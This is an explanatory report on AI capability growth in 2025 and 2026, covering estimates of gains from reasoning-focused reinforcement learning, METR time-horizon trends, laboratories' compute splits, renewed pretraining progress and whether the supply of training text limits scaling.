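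## 2025 to 2026: what the change has meant for the growth of capabilities

Reinforcement learning on reasoning made language models much better at maths, science and programming without a matching increase in training text. Some analysts expected progress to slow once developers could no longer expand this training cheaply, but it had not slowed by the end of 2026, partly because pretraining began to improve faster again. The gains are still largest on tasks whose answers a program can check.

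### The size of the first step

To put a number on the gain from reasoning training, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI compared it with pretraining. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), they estimated how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model's score:

compute-equivalent gain = C_match / C_base

C_base is the compute used to train the ordinary model. Ho and Berg fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models against their compute. C_match is the compute at which this curve reaches the reasoning model's score.

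On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, o1's improvement over GPT-4o was equivalent to using about 9 times the training compute, although reasoning training had probably added less than 20 percent to the compute. Estimates of this multiple for other tests and models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, using ten times the compute requires 3.2 times as much text, so a typical gain on these tests would otherwise have required more than tripling the corpus.

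The estimate is rough because Ho and Berg had few data points and had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. They also left out improvements in pretraining methods, which may have made the gain look smaller than it was.

Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10 percent of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI could compare the two kinds of model, and rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. They barely changed on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can identify where a photo was taken, or on a test of creative writing. Ho and Berg suspect that such tasks are harder to train on, partly because a program cannot easily check a story. But reasoning models also outscored GPT-4.5 on AidanBench, which tests creative answers to open-ended questions, so ease of checking is not the whole explanation.

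### Better training or longer answers

Reasoning models also write more, which accounts for part of their advantage. Ho and Berg tried to separate the effect of longer output from that of reasoning training using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. They assumed that Anthropic had made it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet reasoning training. About half of the gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with extended thinking switched off, so they credited that half to training. But even with it off, the newer model wrote two to three times as many tokens as the older one.

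In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Ord attributes most of the gain to longer answers. Using the same data, Ord estimated how the newer model would have scored with answers as short as the older model's.

| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
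| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Developers still needed the training. An ordinary model gets little from a much higher token limit, and RL taught the newer model to make good use of answers up to 30 times as long. Ord accepts this, and the dispute is mostly about cost. A developer pays for training once, but for long answers every time somebody uses the model.

Two things reduce that cost. Developers can train the next model on the results of long reasoning, as gwern suggested in January 2025, so that it needs fewer tokens for the same problem. Hardware is also getting better at this kind of work. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while total computing capacity had grown by a factor of 2.6.

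### Why analysts expected a slowdown

Ord also used OpenAI's charts to estimate the gains from further RL. In the charts for o1, using 100 times as much compute per answer raised the model's AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent. Using 100 times as much compute for RL raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. A later chart that includes o3 fits this estimate: scores rose from 26 to 88 percent as RL compute increased 10,000-fold.

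Ord estimates that ten times as much RL improved performance about as much as tripling the length of the answers. Matching the improvement from one generation of GPT models to the next, which used about 100 times as much pretraining compute, would take roughly a million times as much RL. The million-fold figure is an educated guess, because it combines the o1 charts with older estimates of how pretraining compares with longer answers.

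At first, scaling up RL still improved capabilities with little additional compute, because RL started from such a small base. The table shows how a tenfold increase in RL compute affects total training compute.

| RL compute as a share of pretraining | After a tenfold increase | Total training compute multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 1.09 |
| 10% | 100% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1,000% | 5.5 |
| 1,000% | 10,000% | 9.2 |

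In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

Epoch AI had made a similar forecast in May 2025 by comparing growth rates. OpenAI had used ten times as much compute to train o3's reasoning as o1's, and released o3 four months after o1. Total training compute at the leading companies was growing by about 4 times a year. If the compute used for RL was less than a thousandfold below that total, it would catch up within about a year and then grow no faster than the total. Epoch AI expected progress in reasoning to slow at that point, though it said better data or algorithms might keep it going. It also warned that developers could run short of suitable problems even sooner.

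Ord links the poor returns to the small amount of information in each reward, but this explains only part of them. If RL taught a model a 10,000th as much per operation as pretraining, every improvement would take 10,000 times as much compute, but each tenfold increase in compute would still bring the same gain. A better explanation is that attempts get longer as training goes on. The length of R1-Zero's attempts grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so the total compute grew with the square of that number. A hundred times the compute therefore allows only ten times as many steps, which halves the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. Developers can reduce this effect by limiting the length of the attempts.

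### How laboratories divide their compute

Few companies publish how much compute they spend on each stage of training, and those that do count it differently.

| Model | Developer and year | RL or post-training compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Microsoft, 2025 | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Nvidia, 2025 | under 1% |
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek, 2025 | 3.75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek, 2025 | over 10% |
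| Grok 4 | xAI, 2025 | about 100% |
| Composer 1.5 | Cursor, 2026 | over 100% |

The first two figures are Epoch AI's estimates. They are low because Microsoft and Nvidia first fine-tuned these models on reasoning traces from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, whose developers had already done the trial and error. The Grok 4 figure comes from a chart that xAI showed at the model's launch in July 2025. DeepSeek's figure for V3.2 and Cursor's for Composer 1.5 cover all post-training. Cursor built Composer 1.5 on an already pretrained model, so its split is weak evidence of how a developer of general models would divide its compute.

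R1-Zero's share is measured in GPU-hours, not operations, and chips perform fewer operations per hour when they generate text than when they process existing text. If R1-Zero generated about 27 billion tokens, RL probably took less than 1 percent as many operations as pretraining.

Epoch AI's forecast started from an estimate that R1's RL cost about 20 percent as much as pretraining. DeepSeek later reported 147,000 GPU-hours, only about 5.5 percent of the 2.7 million it had used for pretraining. Starting from the lower figure would have made the forecast date only two or three months later, because RL compute was growing so quickly.

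If xAI's chart is accurate, the company was using as much compute for RL as for pretraining within months of the forecast. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. The chess experiments described earlier suggest a smaller share for RL, between 20 and 28 percent, but they used far smaller compute budgets.

### Progress since the forecasts

The main measures of progress do not show the expected slowdown. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. The tasks are mostly in software, and their length is the time skilled people need to complete them.

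*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) calculated how fast the horizon had been growing up to August 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gave METR's own estimate in November 2026.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average, as of August 2025 | 210 days | 3.3 times |
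| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9 times |
| January to August 2025 | 135 days | 6.5 times |
| METR, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times |

In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. By November 2026, public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

Despite these numbers, Greenblatt was less enthusiastic in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that a large expansion of RL might cause a sudden leap, with horizons reaching eight hours by August 2025. Developers did greatly expand RL, and progress sped up by about half, but there was no sudden leap.

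The trend seems more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by at most 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks taking 30. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The leading models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this easier range cannot explain the growth since then.

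The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, shows a similar trend. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since o1 appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. RL may not explain all of the acceleration, because Epoch AI's best-fitting date for its start is April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1.

The clearest achievements came in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. *Live Science* reported that about 10,000 agents had found it in 88 hours. That is about a hundred years of work for a single agent, so the result fits Ord's view that the largest gains need a lot of computation while the model is answering.

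Results from models that write no reasoning also support Ord. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that, without a reasoning trace, GPT-5.5 could answer half of the questions that take people about three minutes. The length of question that models can answer half the time in this way has doubled only about once a year since 2019. The questions differ from METR's tasks, so the two trends are not strictly comparable, but doubling once a year is much slower than METR's doubling every 3.6 months.

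### Pretraining speeds up again

The slowdown did not come, partly because pretraining, which many people had written off, started to improve quickly. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Companies normally keep such figures secret. OpenAI measured the losses on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training.

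The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, which show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) calls OpenAI's post the first confirmation of continued progress in pretraining from a company that keeps its models closed.

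There was a lull, and it ended. Ord noted in the essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that GPT-4.5 had used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, but that OpenAI soon withdrew it. The OpenAI data cover only code, and a falling loss can come from more compute, more text or better methods. There are some signs of larger models. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos costs about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which suggests it is about five times as large.

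Pachocki argues that a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that other methods mostly make use of it. OpenAI says its groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model whose loss was about 0.76, and it expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. If the loss keeps falling at the rate seen since February, it would take about five or six months to go from 0.76 to that range, though a few months of data are a weak basis for a forecast.

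Two weeks later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 paper on scaling laws, objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not measure what RL adds. He agrees that loss can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining. But models with the same loss can differ greatly in ability, as the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) show. The capability index in the table is Anthropic's own.

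| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o through better pretraining. o1 gained 15.5 points and o3 gained 22, with almost no change in loss. o1's score is nearly the same on Anthropic's index as on Epoch AI's, so the two scales are probably similar. If so, o1's gain equals about two and a half years of progress at the pace of models without reasoning.

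Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than it seems. From 2024 to early 2026, RL and longer answers greatly improved models whose pretraining had changed little. In 2026 the pretrained models also improved. In the chess experiments, a lower pretraining loss gave RL a higher starting point and faster gains, so the improvements from pretraining and RL should reinforce each other.

The use of AI in research may be another reason for the faster progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much Anthropic's models were speeding up its research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports the assessment's main conclusion that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that research done by AI probably accounts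 for most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Without the unreleased models, the public data also fit a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady pace.

### What 10²⁶ operations imply for text

Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, quoted in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), said that many used far less. Kaplan says that public estimates have usually been too high, and that algorithmic progress has contributed most to the recent growth in capabilities.

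A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is now cheap by the industry's standards. By Epoch AI's figures, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and cost about $6 million. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $200 million. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Most of the money therefore goes to things other than the final training run, such as serving customers and running experiments.

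The forecast that text would run out around 2028 was based on a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, at least 500 times as much compute as these models used. A dense model trained at 20 tokens per parameter with 10²⁶ FLOP needs 18 trillion tokens, about half the size of the largest published corpora. If part of that compute went to RL, pretraining needs even fewer tokens. For models of this kind, the supply of human text was not a hard limit in 2026.

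Sparse models can still need several times as much. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio, they would need 106 trillion tokens, well within the range in which usable text might run out. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI, describes an extreme case, a model that uses 3 billion parameters per token and was trained on 11.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule, training it took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, or one 500th of 10²⁶ FLOP, yet the corpus was nearly as large as the one DeepSeek used for V3.

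Better algorithms can reduce the demand for text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of about six each year. Under the 20-tokens rule, the text needed grows with the square root of compute, so it would fall by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. Training corpora had, coincidentally, been growing by the same factor each year. If algorithms saved text as well as compute, the two trends would cancel out for a developer who wanted only to maintain the same level of ability. But some of these improvements consist of better data, so not all of them can be substitutes for data.

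The savings may be larger for developers who follow the leaders. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, compared with about 3-fold before. The estimate includes gains from post-training, where a follower can learn from a stronger model's outputs, so it overstates how quickly the leaders become more efficient.

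### Whether progress has become narrower

Ord predicted that progress would become narrower as well as more expensive. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that developers never had in mind, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics, so a better score on one test usually meant improvement in areas nobody had measured. With RL, DeepMind's game-playing programs became superhuman at one game after another, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn the next. Ord therefore expected fewer surprising new abilities like those users had found in GPT-3 and GPT-4.

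Experiments with self-play and conversation prompts showed that training a model in one subject improves its performance in related ones, but these experiments used small models and subjects that share a lot of reasoning. Training in one subject can also make a model worse at another, which is why some developers train separate specialist models first.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. Those three measures draw mainly on maths and programming. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that RL rarely covers. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would be hard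 to detect.

METR's newer tasks test judgement more directly. In one, models had to design evaluations for METR's researchers to use, but the staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at tasks that require judgement too. METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

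The gap also appears in ordinary work. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although the two named models lead its capabilities index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark trends with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 percent, the tasks that models could handle inside these companies were 33 to 41 times shorter than the benchmarks implied.

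Naam extrapolated METR's results from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, so the exact ratios are uncertain. Performance on real work is lower but rising quickly. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks unaided in October 2026, twice the share in March. The estimates ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

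Researchers disagree about whether this unevenness will last. In September 2026, three of them discussed it with Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a future in which models master everything that people turn into a benchmark or an environment but still fall short at real work. Millidge thinks this is unlikely, because RL already produces some generalisation in practice.

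John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines Lab, expects the gaps to close one at a time. Each new model catches up with people in some areas, but its remaining weaknesses, such as poor judgement or an inability to check its own work, then hold it back. Schulman said that even a model that writes far more code than a person does not make a researcher 100 times as productive. METR's estimate for Anthropic, a doubling of the pace of progress, is consistent with that.
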